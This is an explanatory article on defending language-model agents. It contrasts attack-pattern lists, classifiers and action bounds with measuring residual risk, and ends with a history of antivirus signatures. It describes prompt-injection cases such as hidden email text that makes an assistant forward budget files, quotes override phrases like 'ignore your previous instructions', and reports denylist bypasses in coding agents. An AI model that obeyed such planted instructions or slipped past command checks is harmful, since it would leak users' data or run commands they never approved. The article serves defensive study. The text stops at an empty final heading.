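# Listing known attack patterns versus measuring residual risk in language model defenses

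## What is the difference between listing attacks and measuring the risk that remains?

Language model security is the work of keeping systems built on large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) from doing harm when someone tries to make them. Many defenses are lists of some kind, such as phrases a filter looks for, commands the software refuses to run, or examples of past attacks used to train a second model. Developers often describe such a defense by its number of patterns or layers of checks, but people who rely on the system usually want to know how much harm to expect with the defense switched on. Testers can estimate that harm by attacking the system and recording what happens, and engineers can reduce it by restricting what the system is able to do.

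### Agents, jailbreaks and prompt injection

A language model by itself only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to software tools that can, for example, send mail, run commands or move money. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, similarly defines an agent as a system that uses outside tools to pursue a user's goals.

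*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop. The model receives the developer's standing instructions and the user's request, sometimes looks up stored documents, reasons about what to do next, and writes a tool call, which names a tool and gives the values to pass to it. Ordinary software carries out the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the loop starts again. Markers separate the developer's instructions, the user's request and the tool results, but the model processes them all as a single sequence, so it can end up following an instruction from a web page. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, compares this with SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

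In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and words a request so that the model produces something its developer has forbidden, such as instructions for a weapon. In a prompt injection, the attacker supplies instructions that compete with the ones the model is supposed to follow. The injection is direct if the attacker types it in, and indirect if the attacker plants it in a web page, document or email that the model will read while working for somebody else. NIST points out that the victim of an indirect injection is often the model's own user. Work on agents mostly concerns indirect injection, which is usually what "prompt injection" means without an adjective.

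Suppose an assistant can read a woman's email and send mail for her, and she asks it to summarize her new messages. One message, from a stranger, looks like a missed-delivery notice but also contains an instruction in invisible type to find her messages about the quarterly budget and forward them to a given address. The assistant reads this instruction along with the rest of the mail and may forward the budget messages. *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, describes a similar case in which the hidden text is an order to delete files, and notes that every step is routine and that the attacker never logs in.

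The slides give a real example of this, EchoLeak, in which one email made Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak files. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* on a campaign whose messages held an ordinary lure for the human and hidden instructions for the human's AI assistant. The security company Barracuda, which analyzed the campaign, did not say how widespread it was. Another of Barracuda's examples was an invoice with hidden instructions for the assistant to add a fake priority task that changed a supplier's payment details.

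### Lists, guards and bounds

The obvious response to an attack is to store a description of it, called a signature, and have a program refuse new inputs that match. For the email assistant, a signature might be the phrase "ignore your previous instructions" or a run of zero-width characters, which take up no room on the screen and so can hide text.

A denylist blocks only what is on it, whereas an allowlist blocks everything that is not on it, including anything new. If the assistant has a denylist of known criminal addresses, an attacker who registered a new address this morning will receive the budget. An allowlist of the woman's colleagues will block mail to that address, but it will also block legitimate mail, such as a message to her new dentist. Marcus Ranum, a designer of early firewalls, called reliance on denylists "enumerating badness".

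A guard is any separate check on a model's inputs, outputs or actions, whether a fixed rule or another model. Many guards are classifiers, which learn from known attacks to score new text. A classifier can recognize a reworded attack, but it still starts from the attacks that somebody happened to collect. The distinction between classifiers and lists is blurry, because a blocklist can catch some rewordings too. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) ran a public contest in which people attacked an email assistant much like the one above. For the second phase, they added a blocklist that stopped the first phase's attacks and close paraphrases of them.

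A bound is a limit on an agent's actions that holds no matter what text the agent reads, as long as the enforcement works. The allowlist of colleagues becomes a bound if software outside the model checks every outgoing message against it. If the allowlist is only a line in the model's instructions, a planted message might override it.

### Three claims about the email assistant

Suppose three companies sell protection for the assistant. One advertises that its product detects 5,000 attack patterns. Another reports that 2 percent of a set of attacks succeeded with its product installed. The third promises that the assistant cannot send mail to a stranger, whatever a message says. All three claims may be true, but a buyer should ask for different evidence for each.

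To back the pattern count, the company has to produce the list and show that the product matches each entry, which is easy enough. This doesn't show how much legitimate mail the product blocks, or whether the attacks it catches are the ones that would have worked.

In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) trained a detector on two large collections of attacks and tested it on harmless texts containing suspicious-looking words such as "ignore". It flagged 65.2 percent of them. Adding harmless texts of this type to the training data cut the false alarm rate (the share of harmless inputs that a guard blocks or flags) to 0.6 percent, but slightly worsened detection on one of the attack collections. Both versions had learned from the same attacks, so a count of known attacks would not have distinguished the nearly unusable detector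 from the tolerable one.

The evidence is mixed on whether detectors catch the more dangerous attacks. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested injections that two production detectors had missed and injections they had caught against small models with no other protection. The missed ones hijacked the model 39 to 44 percent of the time and the caught ones 37 to 46 percent, so the two groups were about equally dangerous. In the first phase of a contest run by Abdelnabi and colleagues, the caught attacks were more dangerous. About 34,000 of 183,000 detected emails got the assistant to call its mail tool, compared with 7,200 of 180,000 undetected ones. Wording an email to avoid detection seems to have made the email less effective at steering the assistant. The length of a product's list of known attacks doesn't show which of these results the product would resemble.

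The 2 percent figure is an attack success rate, measured by running attacks and counting the share of attempts (or of attacked tasks) that reach the attacker's goal. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat such a rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, and argue that it means little until the testers say which probability. In their view, testers have to state who is attacking and with what knowledge and resources, which population of attacks the tested ones represent, and what counts as success. Testers also need a judge, human or automatic, that applies the definition of success correctly, and a rule for repeated tries, since "worked at least once in fifty tries" and "worked on the first try" give very different rates for the same system. The researchers liken comparing two rates without checking these details to comparing two-year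 survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another.

The choice of attacks alone can greatly change the measured success rate. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) reports tests of seven web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks. In a static test, with planted texts fixed in advance, the attacks succeeded on 0.49 to 4.00 percent of tasks, depending on the agent. When the testers made the attacks adaptive, revising each text in response to the agent over up to 64 attempts, the range rose to 30.66 to 95.41 percent. An advertised "2 percent" could therefore describe an agent like the one built on Sonnet 5, which went from 2.05 to 30.66 percent, or one more like the agent built on DeepSeek V3.1, which went from 2.93 to 95.02 percent. NIST adds that any evaluation captures one moment and may underestimate what an attacker with more time or luck would find.

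The promise about strangers covers every message anyone could write, so no sample of attacks can establish it. The evidence has to come from the software. An engineer must show that every route by which the assistant can send something out passes through the check, that the model cannot add names to the approved list, and that "stranger" has a definition a program can apply. Routes are easy to overlook. The Frontier Model Forum mentions attackers who trick an agent into visiting a web address that contains the stolen data. If one such route works, the promise in its broader sense ("nothing leaks to strangers") is false, even if thousands of earlier attacks failed. The usual way to enforce a bound is a reference monitor, a small component outside the model that checks every action against a policy and that nothing can bypass or alter. In the same brief, the Forum recommends approved recipients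 as a remedy for the email attack, but acknowledges that such restrictions make an agent less useful.

### Residual risk as expected loss

The buyer would like all three companies to state the residual risk. NIST's online glossary defines *residual risk* as the "portion of risk remaining after security measures have been applied". The ISO definition on BCMpedia's *Residual Risk* page includes a note that residual risk can contain unidentified risk, which a list of identified attacks leaves out. NIST's *risk* entry describes risk as typically a function of how bad an event would be and how likely it is.

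The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)*, an industry standard, breaks this down into quantities that an analyst can try to estimate: how often attackers act in a given period, the probability that an attack turns into a loss, and the size of the loss. The probability depends on the attacker's time, resources and skill, set against the strength of the defenses. The product of the three is an expected loss:

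expected loss = attempts × chance of success within the attacker's budget × harm per success

An attempt here means one attacker's whole campaign, which may include many emails. The budget is the tries, time or money the attacker has available for that campaign.

The budget belongs in the formula because a small chance per email can add up to a large chance per campaign. If each email had an independent 0.8 percent chance of working, a hundred of them would have about a 55 percent chance of at least one success. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so this calculation is only a starting point. In the contest run by Abdelnabi and colleagues, 839 participants made 461,640 attempts, knowing which defenses they faced and receiving feedback on each submission. Fewer than 1 percent of first-phase submissions succeeded. On the level closest to the example here, the planted email had to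 make the assistant send out a profit forecast found in another message. Of the teams that tried that level, 60 percent eventually beat the text classifier, and 16.6 percent beat all the defenses combined. Across levels, successful teams made an average of 89 submissions before first beating the classifier and 506, nearly six times as many, before first beating a guard that was itself a language model. A reader who saw only the 1 percent figure would badly underestimate a persistent attacker and miss the difference between the two guards.

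In a hypothetical case, 40 attackers a year target an assistant, each with a 25 percent chance of success, and each success costs $20,000 on average. Defending against a list of known attacks lowers the chance of success to 1 percent for those attacks but leaves it at 25 percent for all others.

| Situation | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
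| No defense | 40 | 25% | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| List, when 80% of attackers use listed attacks | 40 | 5.8% | $20,000 | $46,400 |
| Same list, when 10% use listed attacks | 40 | 22.6% | $20,000 | $180,800 |
| Bound on recipients | 40 | 25% | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Measurement alone | 40 | 25% | $20,000 | $200,000 |

The list is the same length in both rows, but the loss differs by a factor of about four because the attackers behave differently. Attackers who know about the list have a reason to use attacks that aren't on it.

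The bound limits what a hijacked assistant can do but doesn't make the assistant harder to hijack. Some harm remains in that row because a hijacked assistant could still mislead its owner or write nonsense to her colleagues. The row also assumes that the enforcement works. If there is a one in twenty chance of a hole that brings back the full $20,000 harm, the average harm per success rises to $1,950 and the expected loss to $19,500. (One could instead count the bound as lowering the chance of success, since an attacker who only wanted to mail a stranger now fails. The product is the same as long as nobody counts the benefit twice.) The Open Group similarly distinguishes controls that make losses rarer from controls that make them smaller.

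Without measurement, the owner of the list can't tell whether 5.8 or 22.6 percent is closer to the truth, although measuring doesn't itself reduce the chance or the harm. The expected loss is an average, so $10,000 a year could mean a similar loss every year or a million-dollar loss once a century. For that reason, The Open Group prefers to estimate both the probability and the damage as ranges.

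### Harmful text and harmful actions

The formula applies to both jailbreaks and hijacked agents, but the numbers have to be measured separately for each. In a jailbreak, the harm lies in what the model writes, and the attacker has that text as soon as it appears, so a rule about who may receive mail doesn't help. The developer has to train the model to refuse, use guards that read the text, or keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model.

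The email assistant does harm through the actions it takes, and the text that triggers them can be innocuous. One successful entry in the contest run by Abdelnabi and colleagues was a chatty note from a coworker with an angry boss, asking for a confirmation to be sent right away and offering pizza and beer as thanks. It contains nothing for a forbidden-content filter to detect, and the same email could be a legitimate request if it came from the right person.

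Success is also easier to establish for actions. A program can inspect a tool call and check whether the mail went to the attacker's address with the right contents. Deciding whether an answer to a jailbreak is harmful takes judgment, and Chouldechova and colleagues stress that common automatic judges are often a poor substitute for the criterion the testers care about. A jailbreak success rate and an injection success rate therefore estimate different things, and averaging them into one security score would produce a number with no clear meaning.

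Injections can also cause one of the two kinds of harm without the other. *BrowseSafe++* distinguishes attacks meant to corrupt the agent's answer from attacks meant to change something in an application. Against the agent built on Sonnet 5, adaptive attacks achieved the first goal on 40.57 percent of tasks and the second on 7.90 percent. Mascellino described a campaign of the first type. Its hidden text could make the assistant's summary present the message as legitimate or urgent, so that the user would open it. The assistant sends nothing in that case, so a rule about recipients does not apply.

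## How do lists of known attacks work, and can such a list ever be complete?

A filter for the email assistant has to judge from the text of a message, or from the action the assistant proposes, whether an attack is under way. If the filter is list-based, what its developers stored determines how much a new attack can differ from the old ones before the filter misses it.

### Text patterns

The simplest filter stores strings of characters and blocks any text that contains one of them. The sample virus in Cohen's *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984) always began with the line 1234567, so a program that refused to run files with that first line stopped it. An attacker who knew about the check only had to change the line to 123456.

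Patterns widen the match, since one rule can cover "ignore previous instructions" along with many variations on it. Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, used a layer of such rules to protect OpenClaw, a personal AI agent. They ran OpenClaw on a real virtual machine with test accounts for email, chat and a cryptocurrency wallet, and tried 169 attacks on it. The pattern layer scans the text before the model reads it, using six families of rules:

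- requests to ignore or replace earlier instructions
- requests to reveal secrets or switch off safety rules
- claims to be the system or an administrator
- attempts to send credentials to an outside destination
- instructions hidden in a page's markup
- data fields with suspicious names, such as ones that mention jailbreaks

Each match produces a severity score, and the layer combines the scores into a verdict of allow, review or block.

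With GPT-5.3-Codex as the underlying model, 27.2 percent of the attacks succeeded without the defense and none succeeded with it. Zhao and colleagues report this result for the pattern layer combined with a second layer that checked every tool call against fixed rules, so the contribution of the patterns is unknown. Seven of those rules covered resources that the benchmark's attacks targeted, such as wallet files and firewall settings. The patterns may have contributed only modestly, because two of the attack templates don't have to tell the model to ignore anything. One puts the malicious request at the end of an ordinary checklist, and the other invents a trail of approvals. A rule about sending credentials away might still catch some of these attacks by their goal.

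A phrase list can be perfect in one narrow sense. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, point out that a simple program can read a text once and determine without error whether it contains any phrase on a finite list. But whether a text contains a listed phrase is a different question from whether it is an attack.

The two come closer together when defenders list what they want to protect. In the tests in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), one defense compared each response with a fixed set of secret values before the user saw it. No secret leaked in 15,000 attacks, while every other defense in the study eventually failed. The defender knew all the secrets, and there were finitely many of them, whereas an attacker has an effectively unlimited choice of ways to ask. (A check for exact strings would presumably still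 miss a secret that the model had encoded.)

### Similarity to stored attacks

A reworded attack may share its meaning with the original but hardly any of its strings. To catch it, a filter can store known attacks as vectors, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. The filter turns each new input into a vector x and compares it with every stored vector v, typically by the cosine of the angle between them:

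similarity = (x · v) / (|x| |v|)

The input counts as a match if its similarity to any stored attack exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches looser paraphrases but also more often flags harmless text, such as a colleague's email about prompt injection.

*PVDetector* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) makes a related comparison without storing any attacks. It is designed for agents with a single job, such as answering questions about recipes. The developer writes around 30 pairs of requests, each with one outside the job (give a reason to recycle) and one inside it (how to make a cake), and records the model's internal activations for both. The average difference between the two sets of activations is a vector v that represents "outside the job". The detector gives a new request with activations h the score (h · v) / |v|, and flags the request if its scores, combined over several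 layers of the network, pass a threshold.

This detector missed fewer than 1 percent of the attacks in the researchers' tests. Wrapping an off-topic request in an injection lowered the request's score, but not to the level of a harmless request. But the approach depends on the job having clear limits. For the email assistant, forwarding the budget messages is a normal task when the owner requests it, so examples of requests outside the job would be much harder to write.

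### Trained classifiers

Developers train a classifier on a large collection of labeled attacks and harmless texts, adjusting its internal weights until its scores separate the two groups. The classifier keeps only the weights, not the individual attacks. It uses the weights to score each new text, and a score above a threshold counts as a match.

This lets a classifier catch rewordings, but it learns whatever distinguished attacks from harmless texts in its training data, which may be vocabulary. For example, the email detector flagged most harmless texts containing words like "ignore".

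Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested whether detectors can recognize attacks that lack the usual vocabulary. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause. In one version, the clause falsely claimed authority, for example by saying that company policy had already authorized the assistant to send acknowledgments. In the other, it merely mentioned that an automatic reply would be fine. They measured how well two of Meta's detectors, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, could tell the versions apart using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen email with the false claim scores higher than a randomly chosen neutral one. Guessing would achieve an AUROC of 0.5. Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59.

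The emails with false claims may not have been more dangerous than the neutral ones. When the user had asked only for a summary, an assistant built on LLaMA-3.3-70B wrongly sent a reply to 54.0 percent of the emails with false claims and 49.8 percent of the neutral ones. So the experiment shows that these classifiers don't detect a false claim of authority, but not that they let through an unusually effective attack.

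Classifiers can also behave very differently on different kinds of text. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared several detectors on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-using tasks, and WASP, a benchmark of web-browsing tasks, measuring performance as the agent's score on tasks without attacks.

| Detector | AgentDojo performance | AgentDojo attack success | WASP performance | WASP attack success |
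|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 22% | 99% | 31% |
| Prompt Guard | 40% | 13% | 99% | 26% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 6–8% | 8% | 13% |
| AgentWatcher | 71% | 0–1% | 99% | 2% |

PIGuard, another trained detector, looks like a good choice on the first benchmark but makes the agent almost useless on the second. Prompt Guard instead lowers the agent's performance on the first benchmark.

The researchers built AgentWatcher themselves, so one would expect it to do well in their comparison. It finds the passages that most influenced the agent's proposed action, and a language model judges them against written rules. The rules mostly define what an injection is (roughly, text that takes control away from the user's task) rather than describe past injections. Even so, the researchers trained the judging model on 20,000 examples.

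A trained classifier is still a kind of signature, because its coverage depends on its training examples. It is harder to inspect than a phrase list, since nobody can tell from the weights which attacks it covers. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that finite training can't certify that a model treats all of the infinitely many phrasings of one instruction alike, even if it does.

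### Command denylists in coding agents

Coding agents write and run shell commands, the typed instructions programmers use to control a computer. A command denylist stores the names of dangerous commands or options. Before a command runs, the software compares its text with the list and either blocks a match or prompts the user to approve it. Such a list can miss dangerous commands, even though commands have a stricter grammar than email, because the same effect can usually be written in many ways and familiar commands have obscure features that the list's author may not know about.

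Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had a denylist of this type. Researchers at the security company Backslash found at least four ways around it, and Information Security Buzz reported that Cursor would retire the denylist in version 1.3. In the meantime, Backslash advised users to switch to Cursor's allowlist, which it called "necessary but not sufficient". Backslash later confirmed that Cursor had removed the denylist completely.

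The allowlist had flaws too. NVD's *CVE-2025-54131*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes one in Cursor versions before 1.3 that let an attacker run commands that weren't on the allowlist. The researcher danusminimus reported another in August 2025 and, in *The Agent Security Paradox When Trusted Commands In Cursor Become Attack Vectors*, dates Cursor's fix to January 2026.

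Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, combined the two kinds of list. It ran certain read-only commands without asking and had a blocklist of patterns meant to catch dangerous uses of those commands. *Pwning Claude Code in 8 Different Ways* (RyotaK, 2026) describes eight ways to run arbitrary commands without the user's approval. Anthropic responded by replacing the blocklist with an allowlist in version 1.0.93. *CVE-2025-66032* (INCIBE, 2025), the entry for these flaws from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists their severity as 8.7 out of 10 and notes that an attacker would need to get untrusted text into the agent's input.

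According to NVD's *CVE-2025-55284*, an earlier flaw came from Claude Code's allowlist of safe commands, which was too broad before version 1.0.4. As a result, the agent could read a file and send its contents over the network without confirmation.

Both kinds of list can therefore be wrong, but an omission is more dangerous in a denylist. A dangerous command missing from a denylist runs, while a command missing from an allowlist triggers an approval request, which is annoying but safe. An allowlist becomes dangerous when it includes a command that can do more than the list's author realized, but the author has only a finite number of entries to check.

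Cursor now describes both its allowlist and its newer classifier as best-effort guardrails, not hard security boundaries. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a log of changes to the product's documentation, shows that by June 2026 the default mode was Auto-review. Cursor's *Run Modes* explains that in this mode, shell commands run in a sandbox (an environment with limited access to files and the network) if they can work there, and the classifier reviews those that need more access. Cursor warns that the classifier can allow commands it should block and block commands it should allow.

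### Cohen's proof that no virus detector is perfect

Cohen showed in 1984 that, for viruses at least, such a list can fail however careful its authors are, so carelessness may not be the only reason these lists failed. He defined a virus as a program that infects other programs, and argued as follows.

1. Suppose there is a procedure D that takes the text of any program, always finishes, and correctly answers "virus" or "not a virus".
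2. An attacker can then write a program, CV, that runs D on CV's own text.
3. The attacker writes CV so that it infects another program if D answers "not a virus", and infects nothing if D answers "virus".
4. If D answers "virus", CV infects nothing. It is therefore not a virus, and D is wrong.
5. If D answers "not a virus", CV infects another program. It is therefore a virus, and D is wrong again.
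6. D is wrong about CV in either case, which contradicts the first step, so no such procedure exists.

The argument doesn't depend on how D works, so it applies to a list of strings, a classifier or a method nobody has invented yet.

Evans reaches the same conclusion in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can answer this question correctly in every case. If we take any program P, prevent it from infecting anything itself, and add code at the end that infects a file, the new program is a virus exactly if P stops. A perfect virus detector would therefore solve the halting problem.

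This result is limited in two ways. The attacker builds CV to defeat one particular detector, and a different detector may easily recognize it. Cohen wrote that for any particular virus, some scheme can detect it, even though any particular scheme can also be evaded. The proof also covers only detectors that never produce false alarms or misses. A detector that always answers "virus" never misses one, but it blocks all software. Cohen suggested defining suspicious behavior in a way that a program can easily check, and accepting both false alarms and misses.

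### Impossibility results for language model filters

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, applied this reasoning to filters on model output. Their first result uses Rice's theorem, a generalization of the halting problem. The theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Models can write programs, so no filter can always determine whether a model's output is, say, malware. The researchers acknowledge that the theorem assumes unlimited memory and so doesn't strictly apply to real computers.

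Their second result covers outputs of limited length. It needs three assumptions:

- The model can apply any reversible transformation that the user describes, such as a cipher, to its output.
- If a text is forbidden, an encoded version is also forbidden for a user who can decode it.
- The filter has no way of knowing which decodings the user has.

Suppose the policy forbids some texts and permits others. For any permitted text z, some reversible transformation turns a forbidden text y into z. The user might know how to reverse it and recover y, so the filter has to forbid z too. The only consistent policies are therefore to permit everything or to forbid everything.

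The argument's weak point is that it allows any transformation. One that turns a specific poison recipe into a specific birthday greeting has to contain the recipe in some form, and an attacker who could write it down wouldn't need the model. Glukhov and colleagues accept that real attackers would use general-purpose transformations that don't depend on knowing the output in advance. An ordinary cipher's output usually looks like gibberish, which a filter could refuse, though it would then also block some legitimate uses. The researchers add that a user can request harmless-looking pieces separately and assemble them afterwards, which a filter can't detect by checking each output alone.

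Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, studied what a filter can do with limited computing time. Their main theorem concerns filters that read the prompt and relies on time-lock puzzles, which hide a message quickly but take a long time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. The attacker puts a harmful instruction inside a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the random choices used to write an innocent-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve it and cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

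The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that the filter is significantly faster than the model, and that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide a message in. The researchers constructed the model for the proof, so the theorem shows that there are models that no fast prompt filter can protect, but leaves open whether the models people use are among them. A second theorem covers output filters, including ones that run for longer than the model, but applies only to harms that neither the filter nor the model can check directly.

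Ball and colleagues admit that the constructed model's behavior is contrived, but they argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. They conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe. This conclusion seems stronger than what they proved, because the main theorem doesn't cover a developer who trained the model or who can run a filter as slow as the model itself.

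*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) gives another impossibility result for defenses that rewrite prompts before the model reads them. It applies if the rewriting is continuous (small changes to a prompt lead to small changes in the rewritten one), leaves safe prompts unchanged, and works on a space of prompts without gaps. Dropping any one of these conditions removes the impossibility. A guard that replaces suspicious prompts with a fixed refusal is not continuous, so it seems to fall outside the result.

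Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give an informal argument that doesn't rely on cryptography or computability theory. Suppose someone emails to request a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The email reads the same whether or not that is true, so a filter with access only to the email must either pass the fraudulent request or block the honest one. This is probably the most relevant of the limits for the email assistant, because it requires no special model and no unusual skill from the attacker. A longer list doesn't help, because the missing information isn't in the text and somebody would have to get it from the department head.

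### How often a filter fails in practice

None of these results gives a failure rate. As Evans stresses, the proof about viruses shows only that every detector is wrong about some input, and a detector could still be right nearly all the time.

Amer and colleagues consider a model that can produce any finite text, and call a guard exact if it blocks every forbidden text and passes every permitted one. An exact guard exists if and only if some algorithm can decide, for every text, whether the policy forbids it. If there is no such algorithm, any guard that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted texts.

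But those infinitely many texts may hardly ever come up. Suppose the outputs in ordinary use follow some probability distribution, and choose a small error rate, say 1 percent. Some finite set of texts accounts for more than 99 percent of the outputs. An allowlist that passes only the permitted texts in this set never lets a forbidden text through, and it wrongly blocks less than 1 percent of outputs. Such a guard exists for every policy, however hard the policy is to decide in general. But there is no general method for building one, because someone would first have to sort the texts in the set correctly into permitted and forbidden.

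An attacker, however, doesn't draw texts at random from ordinary use. Amer and colleagues give a lower bound on the expected loss per use, similar to the expected-loss formula. Suppose a fraction α of uses come from an attacker, who gets a forbidden output past the guard with probability σ, and each such output causes a loss of at least λ. The expected loss per use is then at least α × σ × λ.

If one use in a thousand is an attack, half of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $20,000, the expected loss is at least $10 per use, even if the guard makes almost no errors on ordinary text. Neither the impossibility proofs nor the guard's accuracy on ordinary text gives a value for σ.

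## What happened when antivirus and intrusion detection relied on signatures?

Cohen's proof that no virus detector can be perfect didn't trouble the people who wrote virus scanners. Solomon, whose company S&S sold an early antivirus toolkit, writes in *A Brief History of PC Viruses* that nobody had ever thought a perfect detector was possible. A scanner only had to catch the viruses its users were likely to encounter, and for a few years a short list was enough.

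### From two dozen viruses to fourteen thousand

PC viruses began to spread in 1986, and by the end of 1989 Solomon and his colleagues knew of a couple of dozen. A scanner stored a search string for each virus, perhaps 24 bytes copied from it, and searched every file for all of them. The list then grew quickly. *A View from the Lab* (Morley, 1997) continues the count from the virus laboratory at Solomon's company.

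| Date | Known viruses |
|---|---|
| End of 1989 | a couple of dozen |
| December 1990 | about 150, or 200 to 300 |
| December 1991 | 1,000 |
| February 1992 | 1,300 |
| September 1993 | over 3,000 |
| Mid-1997 | 14,117 (detected by one product) |

Solomon gives both figures for December 1990, so the early counts are rough. Much of the growth came from small changes to existing viruses. Some bulletin boards gave anyone who uploaded a new virus access to everyone else's, and the easiest way to make one was to alter an old virus slightly. From 1992, kits also let people with no programming skill make their own viruses.

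Each new signature took up memory and analysts' time. Under DOS, the scanner had to fit its signatures into 640 kilobytes of memory along with everything else that was running. An analyst who needed a day to take a virus apart could analyze about 250 a year. Scanners could also easily confuse similar viruses and might then apply the wrong repair.

The count was a poor measure of the danger, though. Solomon estimated that the Stoned virus caused over a quarter of all outbreaks, while Lehigh, which destroyed data, never spread beyond the university where it appeared. A signature for Stoned probably did more to protect users than hundreds of signatures for viruses that hardly spread, but it added only one to the count.

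### Polymorphic viruses

Cascade, a virus from 1987, encrypted most of its own code and left only a short decryptor readable, so a search string had to come from the first couple of dozen bytes. That was still enough to recognize it. Mark Washburn then wrote a series of viruses that also varied the decryptor from one copy to the next, which made them the first polymorphic viruses. The longest usable search string was two bytes for the early ones and one byte for a later one, V2P6.

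A two-byte signature is nearly useless because a scanner looking for it would flag a large share of all programs. A byte can take 256 values, so there are 65,536 possible pairs. If the bytes of a harmless program were random, a given pair would appear about once in every 64 kilobytes. A given 24-byte string would almost never appear by chance.

Scanner developers therefore had to replace the string with a small program that tested whether the bytes in a file could be one of the possible decryptors. According to Solomon, this still raised the false alarm rate, because a test that matches many forms is more likely to match an innocent file. He thought a false alarm could be as much trouble as a real virus, since the user goes through the same procedures.

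Many vendors couldn't write such a test because they had been taking their search strings from a newsletter, IBM's scanner or competitors' products. Two years after Washburn's viruses came out, many products still missed them.

Washburn's viruses spread poorly, but Tequila, a polymorphic virus from Switzerland, spread widely soon after it got loose in April 1991. The major scanners did not all detect it reliably until September. Solomon describes users whose scanner missed, say, 1 percent of infected files. They cleaned up the rest, and the virus spread again from the missed files. After enough rounds, their disks held only infections that the scanner couldn't recognize. The users saw fewer infected files each time and concluded that the virus was gone.

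Polymorphism didn't always favor the attacker. In January 1992, a virus writer known as Dark Avenger released a module that could make any virus polymorphic. Researchers expected many new viruses, but only a dozen or two appeared, and a scanner that recognized one virus made with the module could fairly easily recognize all of them.

### The WildList

Large numbers helped sell antivirus software. In 1992 an American vendor forecast that the Michelangelo virus would disable five million computers on March 6, and worried users rushed to buy scanners. Solomon estimates the actual number at between 5,000 and 10,000.

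The WildList began in 1993 as an attempt to replace total counts with something more useful. It listed only viruses that were infecting real users' computers ("in the wild"), and only after at least two of its volunteer reporters had received samples. Landesman (2007), in *The wild WildList*, says the aim was to cut through marketing hype and identify the threats a scanner should detect. The main certification bodies built the list into their tests, and it became the de facto standard.

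Morley had a low opinion of the list. In 1997 it had fewer than 600 entries, but he believed that at least 1,500 viruses were circulating, about a tenth of all known viruses. Each month he received around six new viruses from a distributor in India, and these were not listed until another vendor also found them. A virus that scanners removed without trouble might never be listed, because nobody phoned to report it. He concluded that the list had become an excuse for vendors who had fallen behind.

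His employer was one of four companies that he said processed nearly every virus, so it stood to gain if buyers agreed with him. But the test he proposed would have exposed weaknesses in its product as much as in any other. Each vendor would hand over the viruses it had added detection for in the last six months, and the buyer would run all the competing products against them.

A decade later the gap was much wider. Marx and Dessmann (2007) reported in *The WildList is Dead, Long Live the WildList!* that their testing company, AV-Test, was receiving about 225,000 new malicious files a month, up from around 10,000 at the end of 2004. Since October 1995 the WildList had added an average of 13 entries a month, and never more than 69 in one month.

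These two numbers measure different things. The 225,000 are distinct files, many of them trivial variants of the same program, and some may never have infected anyone. But Marx and Dessmann would have expected 100 to 1,000 new entries a month, so even by their estimate the list was missing most of what belonged on it.

The list's scope was a large part of the problem. It accepted only programs that copy themselves, while criminals had moved on to Trojan horses, which don't spread on their own but can steal passwords and banking codes. The security company Panda Software classed 83 percent of new malware in the first half of 2007 as Trojans and 8 percent as worms. Reporting had also declined, and only 11 of the 84 reporters named in the May 2007 edition had reported anything. The list described infections from 40 to 70 days earlier, and many testers used an edition that was already three months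 old, to give vendors time to catch up.

Microsoft's rankings from July 2007 show that the WildList was still relevant mainly to email. Eight of the ten most active email threats were of a type that the list could include, and almost all of them were old. Only one of the top ten threats on users' desktops was of a type that it could include.

Landesman knew about these faults but still defended the list. She argued that it set a definite standard and that efforts to meet it had improved detection across the industry. By then, criminals were distributing fake scanners that installed malware or charged people for removing infections that didn't exist. Ordinary users needed a simple, widely accepted way to tell these from real products.

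This is a good argument for having a minimum standard, because a fake scanner would presumably fail the test. But passing it shows only that a product recognizes samples its vendor has had weeks or months to study. Marx and Dessmann wanted to know how well the product would have protected a user when those samples were new. They suggested taking an archived version of each product from the end of a month and testing it against that month's malware.

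### Ranum's case for listing the good programs

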